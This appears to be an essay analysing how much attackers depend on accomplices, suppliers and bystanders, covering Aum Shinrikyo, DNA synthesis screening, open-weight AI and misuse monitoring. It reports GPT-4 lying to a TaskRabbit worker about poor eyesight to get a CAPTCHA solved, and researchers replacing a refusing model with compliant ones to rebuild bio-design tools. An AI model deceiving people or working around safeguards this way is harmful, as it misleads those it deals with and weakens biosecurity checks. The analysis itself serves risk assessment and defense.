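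Some months before the subway attack, Aum destroyed its purest sarin because it feared the police would find it. On March 18, 1995, Asahara learned that a police raid was probably coming. He ordered his followers to prepare sarin for an attack on Tokyo, most likely to prevent the raid, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. Two days later, five men released an impure batch on subway trains during the morning rush. Thirteen people died and about 6,000 needed treatment. The police raided the group anyway on March 22.

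CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the combined death toll of the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks at 20. The Senate staff believed the leaders were willing to kill hundreds of thousands. Bleek says roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the group's crimes. Even if we count only those members, the two attacks killed fewer than two people per perpetrator.

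### What kept the cult from doing more

Hardly anyone refused, so this case supports Kelly less than it appears to. Danzig and colleagues found no open resistance when the leaders moved from ordinary weapons to germs and chemicals. Several members had doubts, but with one or two exceptions these did not change what they did. Nakagawa became depressed after taking part in the murder of the Sakamoto family. Asahara shut him in a tiny cell for a month and played videos of his own sermons day and night, and Nakagawa came out trusting him more. Toshihiro Ouchi, who helped to kill the member who wanted to leave, testified that Asahara always assigned several people to a crime, and that they watched one another, each thinking someone else would object if something was wrong.

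On this evidence, adding accomplices can weaken resistance. Each new accomplice shares the responsibility and could inform on the others. Once he has taken part, he can't go to the police without confessing. Danzig also told the journalist Julian Morgans that violence strengthens a group's commitment. The followers who left in large numbers were those who had campaigned in the 1990 election. Campaigning had brought them back into contact with ordinary life and with people outside the group, though they hadn't necessarily learned anything new about the group itself.

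Aum's precautions against exposure limited what it could do. To keep the weapons secret, the leaders did most of the important work themselves, which cut them off from nearly everyone who knew how to do it. Endo had worked with viruses, but he was trying to grow bacteria. When the sprayings failed, he blamed the spraying equipment and others blamed the bacteria, and they couldn't ask anyone outside the circle. The group also tried and failed to hire a Russian engineer with experience making sarin.

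Asahara's authority made this worse. Endo kept control of his program because of his religious rank and his success at raising money. Tsuchiya knew more chemistry than his superiors, but when he objected to a production method in April 1994, Murai scolded him. CNAS reports that leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

So Kelly's second reason did limit Aum, but indirectly. The leaders expected outsiders to talk, so they kept the team small, and it lacked the necessary skills. This protects the public less reliably than refusal would. A group that already had the right specialists or a government's help would not have to choose between secrecy and skill, and an AI system that gave expert advice in confidence might have given Aum some of the expertise it lacked without the risk of bringing in outsiders.

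Aum is also only one case, and a strange one. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of Danzig's research, thinks the biological program had so many faults that fixing any one of them would have made no difference. He blames much of the failure on a lack of tacit knowledge about handling living organisms. Police pressure also contributed, though the police were generally lax. After police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the group expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Nakagawa told the interviewers that Aum would have managed mass production with a few more years. He may be wrong, but the group was getting better at making sarin when it attacked, so the attack's low death toll is a poor guide to what Aum would have done by 2000.

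### The chance that nobody talks

Helpers who know the purpose can also resist by telling someone. Suppose each insider has the same chance *p* of giving the secret away in any one year, and that they act independently. The calculation is then the same as for a century without an attack, except that it counts person-years instead of years. With *n* insiders and *t* years, there are *nt* of them:

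chance that the secret survives = (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If *p*, each person's yearly chance of revealing a secret, is 1 percent, ten people have a 74 percent chance (0.99^30) of keeping it for three years. For 1,000 people, the chance is less than one in ten trillion. This is Kelly's claim in its most favorable form, since having a hundred times as many helpers makes a likely success almost impossible.

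But the 1 percent is invented. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate *p* from real cases, in order to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would need too many people to keep quiet. He used three secrets that came out:

- The US National Security Agency's internet surveillance program PRISM, with up to 30,000 people over six years.
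- The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, with up to 6,700 people over 25 years.
- Faulty forensic work at the FBI, with up to 500 people over six years.

Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and calculated the smallest *p* that would produce this. He got about 4 in a million for PRISM and for Tuskegee, and about 245 in a million for the FBI.

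The table applies the simple formula to three years. The last column gives the number of insiders at which the secret has a 50% chance of lasting all three years.

| Yearly chance that one insider talks | Secret survives with 10 insiders | Secret survives with 1,000 insiders | Insiders for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (invented) | 74% | practically 0% | 23 |
| 0.0245% (Grimes, FBI) | 99.3% | 48% | about 940 |
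| 0.000409% (Grimes, PRISM) | 99.99% | 98.8% | about 56,000 |

A thousand people therefore cannot keep a secret for three years at some values of *p*, but almost certainly can at others. Grimes writes in his abstract that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. At his lowest value of *p*, though, a thousand people would have only a 4 percent chance of being exposed within ten years. He regards that value as deliberately generous to the conspirators and expects the true one to be much higher.

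His own equation gives different results from the simple formula for large groups. It sets the expected number of leaks per year at 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which can never exceed one, however many insiders there are. With *p* at 1 percent, 1,000 people would have a 5 percent chance of keeping a secret for three years instead of practically none. The cap also explains why his estimates for the largest supposed conspiracies, with 400,000 people or more, all fall between three and four years, since at one expected leak a year the chance of exposure reaches 95 percent after three years. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a different error, which affected groups whose size changes over time. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, still uses the cap.

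The more serious objections are to the data. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. The cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, so the study was hardly a secret in the usual sense. The headcounts are for whole institutions, so Grimes's 30,000 for PRISM is the entire staff of the agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who objects that the people who exposed these secrets had not been conspirators. Hagen thinks this goes a little too far, since all three were at least inside the institutions and well placed to find out.

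Using only exposed secrets makes *p* too high, while counting people who knew nothing makes it too low. If only 300 people at the agency knew about PRISM, the rate per insider would be a hundred times Grimes's figure. His lowest rate is really a rate per employee, so an assessor who applies it to a dozen people who know they are planning a massacre will greatly underestimate the chance that one of them talks.

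Two of the projects above suggest that leak rates near 1 percent per person per year are realistic, and that a leak often fails to expose the project. US Army counterintelligence investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information on the Manhattan Project, mostly between 1943 and 1945. For 130,000 people over two years, that is about 0.6 percent per person per year. Most of the leaks were fragments that meant little to whoever heard them. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave away far more, but he gave it to the Soviet Union, which wanted its own bomb and had no reason to expose the American project.

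Aum had a dozen insiders over about six years, or about 72 person-years. At least one of them, Kazuaki Okazaki, leaked a secret. He had helped kill the Sakamoto family, and in early 1990 he ran off with about $1.5 million of the group's money. He sent the police an anonymous map of where the child's body lay, but they searched and found nothing. He also bargained with Asahara for a share of the money in return for his silence. One leak in 72 person-years is a rate of 1.4 percent a year per insider, but this is only a rough indication, and the leak was about a murder, not the weapons. Still, an insider tipped off the police five years before the subway attack, and the tip didn't stop the group.

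For a forecast, then, *p* has to be the chance that an insider tells someone who understands it, believes it and can act before it is too late. That is lower, perhaps much lower, than the chance that an insider talks at all. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, adds that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their aim. This is true of nearly any attack. Ten people who plan for three months have a 97.5 percent chance of keeping the secret even if *p* is 1 percent, so the risk of a leak offers little protection against small, quick plots. It offers much more against a project that takes a hundred knowing helpers several years.

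The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Insiders watch each other, and killing one who wants to leave may silence the rest. But one person's confession can also lead others to confess.

### Why helpers may go along

The formula counts only people who know the secret, and an organizer can keep that number low by dividing the work, as Groves did. Bleek thinks many of the ordinary members who staffed Aum's weapons plants didn't know what they were helping to make.

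An organizer can also hire outsiders and lie to them. In February 2017 two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterward. Both said men had paid them to play pranks for a video show and they thought this was another one. Malaysian prosecutors dropped the murder charges. The women did the part most likely to lead to arrest, and because they didn't know it was an attack, the organizers didn't have to find anyone willing to commit murder.

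More often, the hired person knows that the job is illegal but not what it is for. In March 2024, a group of men burned a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. The organizer, Dylan Earl, had agreed to the attack with Russia's Wagner Group over Telegram and recruited others to carry it out. A British court sentenced him to 17 years in prison in October 2025. The men who lit the fire only had to be willing to commit arson for money, and far more people will do that than will knowingly work for a hostile state.

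An AI can also do the hiring. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, the model, with some help from the testers, got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model falsely replied that it had poor eyesight. RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for in-person errands, opened in February 2026. Criminals have always been able to split a job among strangers, but someone has had to find and brief those strangers and answer their questions. If an AI agent does this, the organizer no longer needs a human go-between, who would have known more about the plan than anyone else hired.

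Deception works best for simple tasks. A courier can't tell what a sealed parcel is for, but a chemist can usually work out the purpose of a reaction, and better chemists are harder to fool. So the helpers who are hardest to replace are often also the hardest to deceive. The assessor has to ask what these helpers would do if they knew the project's purpose.

Many of these people might obey. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were taking part in a study of learning. An experimenter instructed them to give a man in the next room a stronger electric shock each time he answered wrongly. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the best-known version, 26 of the 40 volunteers (65 percent), all men, went up to the maximum of 450 volts.

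Milgram's variations on his obedience experiment are more useful here than the famous figure. When the volunteer did only a supporting task, as most helpers do, and someone else pressed the switch, 37 out of 40 continued to the end. When two other supposed volunteers, who were actors, refused to go on, only 4 out of 40 continued to the end. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed. People refuse more readily when the person in charge is out of the room, or when they see others refuse, as soldiers sometimes have when told to fire on a crowd.

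Later experiments, which stopped much earlier for ethical reasons, found similar rates of obedience. Jerry Burger reported in 2009 that 70 percent of his American volunteers were ready to go on after 150 volts, compared with 82.5 percent in the corresponding version of Milgram's experiment. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people pressed the last of ten switches. Neither experiment tested how many would have gone on to 450 volts. Gina Perry and colleagues went through Milgram's records and reported in 2020 that the volunteers who thought the shocks were real were more likely to stop than those who didn't.

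An experiment also lasts less than an hour and takes place in the laboratory of a respected university. Someone who works on a weapon for a year has time to think it over and to talk to a spouse. That should make refusal more likely, though it didn't in Aum, where members had given up their families and jobs and had hardly anyone outside the group to talk to.

A project that can't replace anyone who refuses can fail even when most people would obey. Suppose it needs ten particular people, each with an independent 65 percent chance of agreeing. The chance that all ten agree is 0.65^10, or about 1.3 percent. At 92.5 percent, the rate in Milgram's version with the supporting task, it is 46 percent. But if anyone with the right training will do, the organizer can keep asking, and at 65 percent he will need to approach about 15 people to find ten. About five will refuse, and any of them could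 call the police.

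## Trace the materials, equipment and services that others must supply

A project usually depends on the work of many more people than join it. Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958), an essay narrated by a pencil, claims that no single person knows how to make one. Some people fell the cedar, others mine the graphite, and others make the saws. In an introduction to the essay, Milton Friedman wrote that none of the thousands of people involved take part because they want a pencil, and that some would not know what a pencil is for.

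The British design student Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster without all those people. The Independent's *How to make a toaster* reports that he took apart a £3.94 toaster and found 404 parts. He then spent nine months traveling 2,000 miles around Britain to gather materials for his own, and wrecked three microwave ovens in the process. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* gives the final cost as £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price. Thwaites called the result a "half-baked, handmade pastiche" of the shop toaster.

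A person who can't make a toaster can still buy one for £3.94, so this is weaker evidence for Kelly than it seems, even if it suggests that one person couldn't make a doomsday machine. The man who drove a truck into the crowd in Nice had rented it, and he didn't need to know how to cast an engine block. Friedman's thousands of strangers are all helpers, and they are the least likely to refuse, because they sell to whoever pays and never learn what the buyer intends.

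A supply chain limits one person only if it has a chokepoint where sellers check their customers, so its length is a poor measure of how much it limits him. The checks work only if the project has no substitute for the product, there are few sellers, and those sellers can tell a dangerous order from an ordinary one. Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals through companies it had set up, and the orders looked like ordinary business to the sellers.

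### Fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The plants that make these materials are huge, and governments own or closely supervise them. Nearly all countries without nuclear weapons also let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their records of the materials. An outsider can't order either material from a plant and would have to steal it or buy it from a thief. Police have caught smugglers with weapons-usable material several times since the early 1990s, but most had only grams, and a bomb takes kilograms.

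Controls on the equipment have been weaker. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003 American and European authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. The Malaysian company that made the parts said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. But Khan's customers were governments, and Libya still had no bomb after years of buying.

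The world also has well over 1,000 tons of highly enriched uranium, which will stay usable for longer than anyone can plan for. Keeping it from attackers therefore depends on guards as much as on sellers, and an insider may get past both. AI changes little here, because someone with good advice still needs the uranium.

### Made-to-order DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies. The customer sends a sequence, the string of letters that specifies the molecule, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by EBRC, an American consortium of bioengineers, notes that a piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself but that a skilled person may be able to use it to rebuild a virus.

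*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares DNA with more than 200 other points at which someone might stop a biological attack and finds none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA. Unlike an order for pipettes, which doesn't show what the buyer plans to make, a DNA order includes the sequence the customer wants, and the seller can compare it with a list of dangerous ones as well as see who the customer is. Price is no longer much of an obstacle. The DNA for one small virus cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today.

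Screening of DNA orders began after a reporter for The Guardian ordered a segment of smallpox DNA in 2006 and had it delivered to a London apartment. In 2009, according to EBRC, five large producers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screen orders under a shared protocol. *Competitive Compliance* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) says the consortium represents most of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But an attacker needs only one willing supplier, however small. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 percent in the EU.

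Tests show that the screening is weak. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. Its methods were controversial, but the think tank IFP reports that several unpublished studies, developed with help from industry and governments, support the general finding. IFP's own writers had a fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. However, there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

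The lack of known cases is also one reason suppliers don't check more carefully. Comparing sequences is cheap, and free software can do it. Checking customers costs more, about $14 each with a human reviewer, though AI assistance cut this to $1.18 in one study. A company that skips the checks saves money, while other people would suffer nearly all the harm from a mistake.

How many suppliers have to screen before it helps? IFP modeled this with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande and found that going from 10 to 20 percent of suppliers achieves almost nothing, but that the benefit rises quickly after 50 or 60 percent. It wants more than 80 percent by 2030. A much cruder calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose screening catches 90 percent of dangerous orders, and a buyer who can't tell which suppliers screen tries up to three of them at random. If a share *c* of suppliers screen, each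 try fails with probability 0.9*c*, and

chance that the buyer gets the DNA = 1 − (0.9*c*)^3

This assumes that a supplier who catches the order only refuses it. If the supplier also reports the order and the police stop the buyer, the buyer cannot try again, and the chance is 1 − 0.9*c*.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Buyer succeeds if suppliers only refuse | Buyer succeeds if the first caught order ends the attempt |
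|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 20% | 99.4% | 82% |
| 50% | 91% | 55% |
| 80% | 63% | 28% |
| 100% | 27% | 10% |

The inputs are invented, but the difference between the last two columns doesn't depend much on them. At 80 percent coverage, reporting cuts the buyer's chance by more than half, while a refusal that nobody else hears about only delays him.

The calculation also leaves out people who never place an order because they are afraid of being caught. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. For the same reason, IFP doesn't want lists of the suppliers that screen to be published.

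### The law on DNA screening

The new American policy will probably make some such list necessary, because it limits which suppliers researchers may use. The White House issued the policy on November 5, 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same rule applies to benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

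To be certified, a supplier must screen every order above a short minimum length, verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology will set the standards and test whether suppliers meet them. Benchtop machines must reject any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

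These penalties apply only to people who have grants to lose. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, or suppliers that sell only to them. It therefore affects the lone outsider least, although he may still be screened, because a supplier that also sells to grant holders may find it simpler to screen everyone.

Congress could close the gap. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis companies screen all orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The Senate bill's text calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops something more comprehensive. The House has a similar bill. In mid-November neither had become law, and NTI was urging Congress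 to merge them and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

Europe planned to require screening but had not yet done so in June 2026, when IFP surveyed the field. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would mostly reduce regulation, but it would also make screening a legal requirement in the EU. The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in 2024 and has since called mandatory screening a priority. One British analysis put the benefit to society at £3.50 for every £1 spent, though any such estimate depends on a guess about how likely a man-made pandemic is.

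American rules may have some effect abroad in the meantime. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even without a treaty. One German supplier told IFP that it had begun using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

Even people who have worked on screening for years are preparing for it to become less useful. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, which funds much of this work, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that technical advances over the previous six months, including AI agents, have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are changed. They expect to fix this, but would give screening a lower priority if they couldn't. Sentinel Bio is also starting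 to work on other chokepoints, such as automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire, and on better ways of passing warnings to the police.

### Access to strong AI

A company that hosts an AI model on its own computers handles every request and can watch for misuse over many conversations, so it may learn far more about a customer's purpose than a DNA supplier does. The developer of an open-weight model can refuse access only before it releases the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who has them can then copy them. Uranium, by contrast, can be in only one place at a time, and a company has to make and ship DNA for each order.

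Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to use that moment by removing material about cyberattacks from its model's training, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is good at programming will be fairly good at attacking programs, whatever its developer leaves out of its training. Moonshot released the weights on November 4, 2026. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

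The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best hosted ones, so a hosting company's refusal delays a determined person, perhaps by less than a year. Price is also a temporary barrier. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100,000 today would cost about $600 in two years. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent within 18 months. Long real projects are harder than benchmarks, and their cost may not fall as quickly. But an assessor shouldn't count on the cost of AI to keep out a loner with modest savings for more than a year or two.

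Some proposals would restrict specialized tools instead of general models. Biologists use AI models trained on biological data to design proteins and other molecules. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes several levels of access, depending on how risky the tool is and how much the user could do with it. Restricting access works only if people without it can't rebuild the tool.

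In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested whether AI agents could do the rebuilding. They gave each agent the original training data and either the whole scientific paper describing the tool or only its abstract. The agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers then compared the agent's version of the tool with the original on a single measure of performance.

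The first tool, a commercial program that designs molecules, has private code. All four AI models in the test matched it, with average scores between 99 and 102 percent of the original's. The second, ProteinMPNN, finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 110 percent of ProteinMPNN's score with the full paper and 101 percent with only the abstract. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reached 98 percent on its best attempt. The average attempt cost about $13 for the commercial program and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

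None of the agents clearly rebuilt the third and most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about as well as the original, but its program mostly looked up known structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60 percent at best, and its structures were much less varied than the original's.

A score above 100 percent means only that the agent worked harder on the one thing being measured, not that it built a better tool. The result for the commercial program is also less impressive than it looks, because the measure was how many of the molecules were chemically valid, and nearly all of the original program's already were. The other two tools are public, so the AI models may have seen the code in training, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that some models had memorized parts of it. Perhaps most important,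 the researchers supplied the training data, which a developer who wanted to protect a tool could keep private. Still, the experiment suggests that withholding the code may not be enough to control a simple tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, similarly warns that AI agents could weaken rules that rely mainly on restricting single tools or datasets.

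The researchers also tried to include Claude Fable 5, another hosted Anthropic model, but it refused. They instead used models that would do the task, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. As with DNA, one supplier's refusal doesn't help much if another supplier agrees.

### Physical work

Even a perfect copy of a design tool produces only a design, and a person or machine must then do the laboratory work. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have automated part of this work in a laboratory called AutoDNA, which they described in Nature in 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language, and AI agents plan the experiment and run the instruments. In one demonstration, the laboratory stored a digital message in DNA and read it back.

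In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Stephen Turner (2026) reports that people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents (the chemicals that the experiments use up), restocked supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no living cells or animals, and the paper doesn't test whether a novice could use the system to do something dangerous.

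The people who restock AutoDNA work for the laboratory and would do the same job whatever the experiment was for, so this list does not show that the user still needs accomplices. They are more like Friedman's pencil makers than Aum's chemists. This kind of automation replaces a skilled assistant, who would probably understand the experiment, with technicians who need not know what it is. It also adds a new supplier that could check customers. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou calls for screening experiments before the machines carry them out. At present, AutoDNA simulates each set of instructions to catch technical errors, but this would not stop a dangerous experiment with correct instructions.

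AI systems depend on physical work in the same way. They run on chips that very few companies can make, in data centers that need a great deal of electricity and technicians to replace failed parts. If those people all stopped working, the AI would stop too. This dependence limits what an AI system could do without human support, and it gives governments some power over AI companies because they can restrict chip exports. But it does little to limit an individual customer. Kelly's villain would struggle to keep three computers running, while someone who pays for a hosted model has a data center's staff to keep the computers running for him, and they don't know what he is using the model for.

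The largest open-weight models need more memory than a home computer has, so most people who want to run one have to rent a server. The company that rents it out could also stop a harmful use, but such companies don't normally look at what their customers run. A person who buys enough hardware avoids that check too. He still needs electricity and eventually spare parts, but the companies that sell them have little reason to ask what he is doing.

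## Ask who would notice and could step in

Even someone with no accomplices usually has family, colleagues, online contacts and people they buy from. The power company won't ask what a man is doing in his garage, but his sister or a neighbor might. What these people notice matters only if it reaches somebody who can act in time, as with insiders who leak a secret.

### What other people knew

Lone attackers often give themselves away beforehand, which researchers call leakage. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 lone-actor terrorists. In 79 percent of cases, other people knew about the person's extremist ideology. In 64 percent, family or friends knew that the person intended to commit terrorism, and in 58 percent, someone knew details of the preparations.

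Other counts are lower. The FBI's 2019 study covered 52 men who carried out lone attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. HSToday reports that in a quarter of those cases at least one person knew about the planning or preparation. In European data from the British think tank RUSI, 46 percent of lone attackers showed outward signs of extremist beliefs or of an intention to act (RUSI, 2016).

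The 58 and 25 percent figures probably differ largely because the studies included different people. Gill, Horgan and Deckert counted people who only planned an attack, and some of those plans must have failed because somebody talked. They also counted some pairs, in which each member's partner knew the plan. The FBI studied attacks that went ahead, so its figure is the better guide to attackers who get through, but it understates how often people who plan attacks reveal their plans. Most of the FBI's attackers kept their plans to themselves, but bystanders had expressed concern about the attacker's behavior in every case, according to Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'*.

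It also matters whom they tell. In 31 American cases of lone plots inspired by Islamic State, the plotters tended to announce their support for the group in online posts that anyone could read. They more often shared their actual plans by word of mouth, with people they took for sympathizers. Such listeners are unlikely to report the plot unless they are undercover agents.

### Looking back from the attack

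These studies start with people who attacked or tried to, and look back through their lives for warning signs. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, applied 18 warning indicators to the man who murdered 11 people in a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, and found 72 percent of them. It's hard to say how big a missed opportunity this was without knowing how many harmless people would score as high.

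*The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the general public to find out what is normal. The terrorists were more likely to be unemployed and to have criminal convictions, military experience or a diagnosed mental disorder, and less likely to have children. But millions of harmless people are also unemployed or have been in the army.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 50 million adults, ten of them will carry out a lone attack next year, and eight of those ten will say something alarming first. Suppose also that one in a thousand of the other adults says equally alarming things but never acts on them. That adds about 50,000 harmless people, so only about one alarming person in 6,250 is a future attacker. Seeing someone prepare is much stronger evidence. If a quarter of the attackers let somebody see their preparations, and only one harmless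 adult in a million does anything that looks similar, then about one in 21 of the people who seem to be preparing is a future attacker.

Ebbrecht's (2025) research review, *Lone-Actor Grievance-Fueled Violence*, describes the same difficulty as telling signal from noise. Most angry or violent talk, especially online, is noise. Ebbrecht thinks it is more likely to be a signal when it gets more intense or comes with other risk factors, such as isolation, a personal crisis or contact with extremists. Ebbrecht also thinks no checklist can replace a close look at the particular person.

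These studies are also biased in the other direction, because they include only cases where social control failed. If a brother talks a potential attacker out of an attack, or a friend gets him into treatment, the case never enters a database of attackers.

The same problem affects the claim in HSToday's *Top 5 Tips from the FBI* that people whose worrying behavior nobody reported were 16 times more likely to become active shooters than those whom somebody reported. Reporting may well help. But the FBI learns about worrying people who never attack mostly through reports, so comparing them with attackers tends to make reporting look effective whether or not it is.

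### Why people don't tell

According to the same FBI advice, bystanders took no action in more than half of the cases. This is partly because the people best placed to notice have the most to lose. CNA's *Empowering Bystanders To Report Concerns About Violent Extremism* (2026) lists fear of retaliation, stigma and damage to the relationship, distrust of the authorities, and confusion about how to report as barriers to reporting. In a British study, the security research center CREST found that most people would go to the police only after trying to dissuade the person themselves and asking family, friends or a community leader for advice.

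Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, mailed bombs for 17 years while living alone in a Montana cabin, and he told nobody. When newspapers published his manifesto in September 1995, his brother David and David's wife thought they recognized the ideas. They compared it with Ted's old letters, hired a private investigator and found a lawyer before going to the FBI early in 1996. Agents arrested Ted that April. A brother's delay of several months is understandable, but many attacks take less time to prepare.

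Sellers have no such loyalty. In 2011 a chemical supplier and a freight company both reported an order by Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas who was gathering materials for a bomb. He had no known accomplices and received a life sentence. The same year, Norwegian customs gave the security service a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemical retailer. One of them was Anders Behring Breivik, who carried out the Oslo and Utøya attacks that July. The service did not follow up in time. His purchase was small, and the problem was again to separate signal from noise, this time among dozens of names rather than 50,000.

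### Controls on trusted insiders

Insiders such as Lubitz don't need to buy anything suspicious, so their employers have to watch them in other ways. One way is to make them depend on a second person. Under the US Air Force's two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two must know the job well enough to spot a wrong move. In an underground missile launch center, two officers have to turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

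The rule depends on the second person paying attention and being willing to object. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several crews should have checked the missiles, but none did so properly, and nobody realized the warheads were missing for about 36 hours. Nobody intended harm, but such crews would not have stopped someone who did. Adding more checkers may not help much if each relies on the others.

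Under the rule adopted after the Germanwings crash, a flight attendant usually entered the cockpit when one pilot left. For this to work, the attendant would have to recognize what the remaining pilot was doing and stop him within seconds. European regulators relaxed their advice in 2016, and the German airlines dropped the rule the next year, arguing that it created a new risk by keeping the cockpit door open for longer.

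Even another pilot may step in too late. According to the American investigation of the EgyptAir crash, the captain returned to the cockpit and tried but failed to pull the plane out of its dive. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain put some of the engines into reverse just before landing in Tokyo. The other crew members fought him for the controls, and 150 of the 174 people on board survived.

Vetting means checking people before trusting them, and sometimes again later. It relies on dangerous people showing signs of danger when they are checked, and on the examiner having the facts. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie detector tests during the years he was selling secrets to Moscow. Bruce Ivins, the Justice Department's suspect in the anthrax letters, had a long psychiatric history. A panel of experts that reviewed his records concluded in 2011 that this history should have disqualified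 him from holding a security clearance, and that the Army could have found it if anyone had pursued it.

Access logs record who opened a door or a file, but somebody has to read them and be able to tell unusual behavior from normal work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's own case system for his name to find out whether anyone suspected him. The system recorded his searches, but nobody was checking the records. In the Ivins case, investigators learned from door records that he had spent an unusual number of nights alone in his secure laboratory shortly before the anthrax mailings, but only after people had died.

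### The AI provider as a witness

Companies that host AI models watch for misuse with automated filters called classifiers, which scan conversations and can block an answer or alert a human reviewer. Investigators can then look at the customer's earlier requests and internet connection, and at other accounts that share the connection.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes what this kind of monitoring found. Five of its cases involve biological research that might support weapons development, though most of the report is about other matters, including computer intrusion.

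| Research | User | What Anthropic saw |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Apparently civilian researchers, for work at a military institute | A grant application, which a classifier blocked |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution | Thousands of messages over several weeks, all with older, weaker models |
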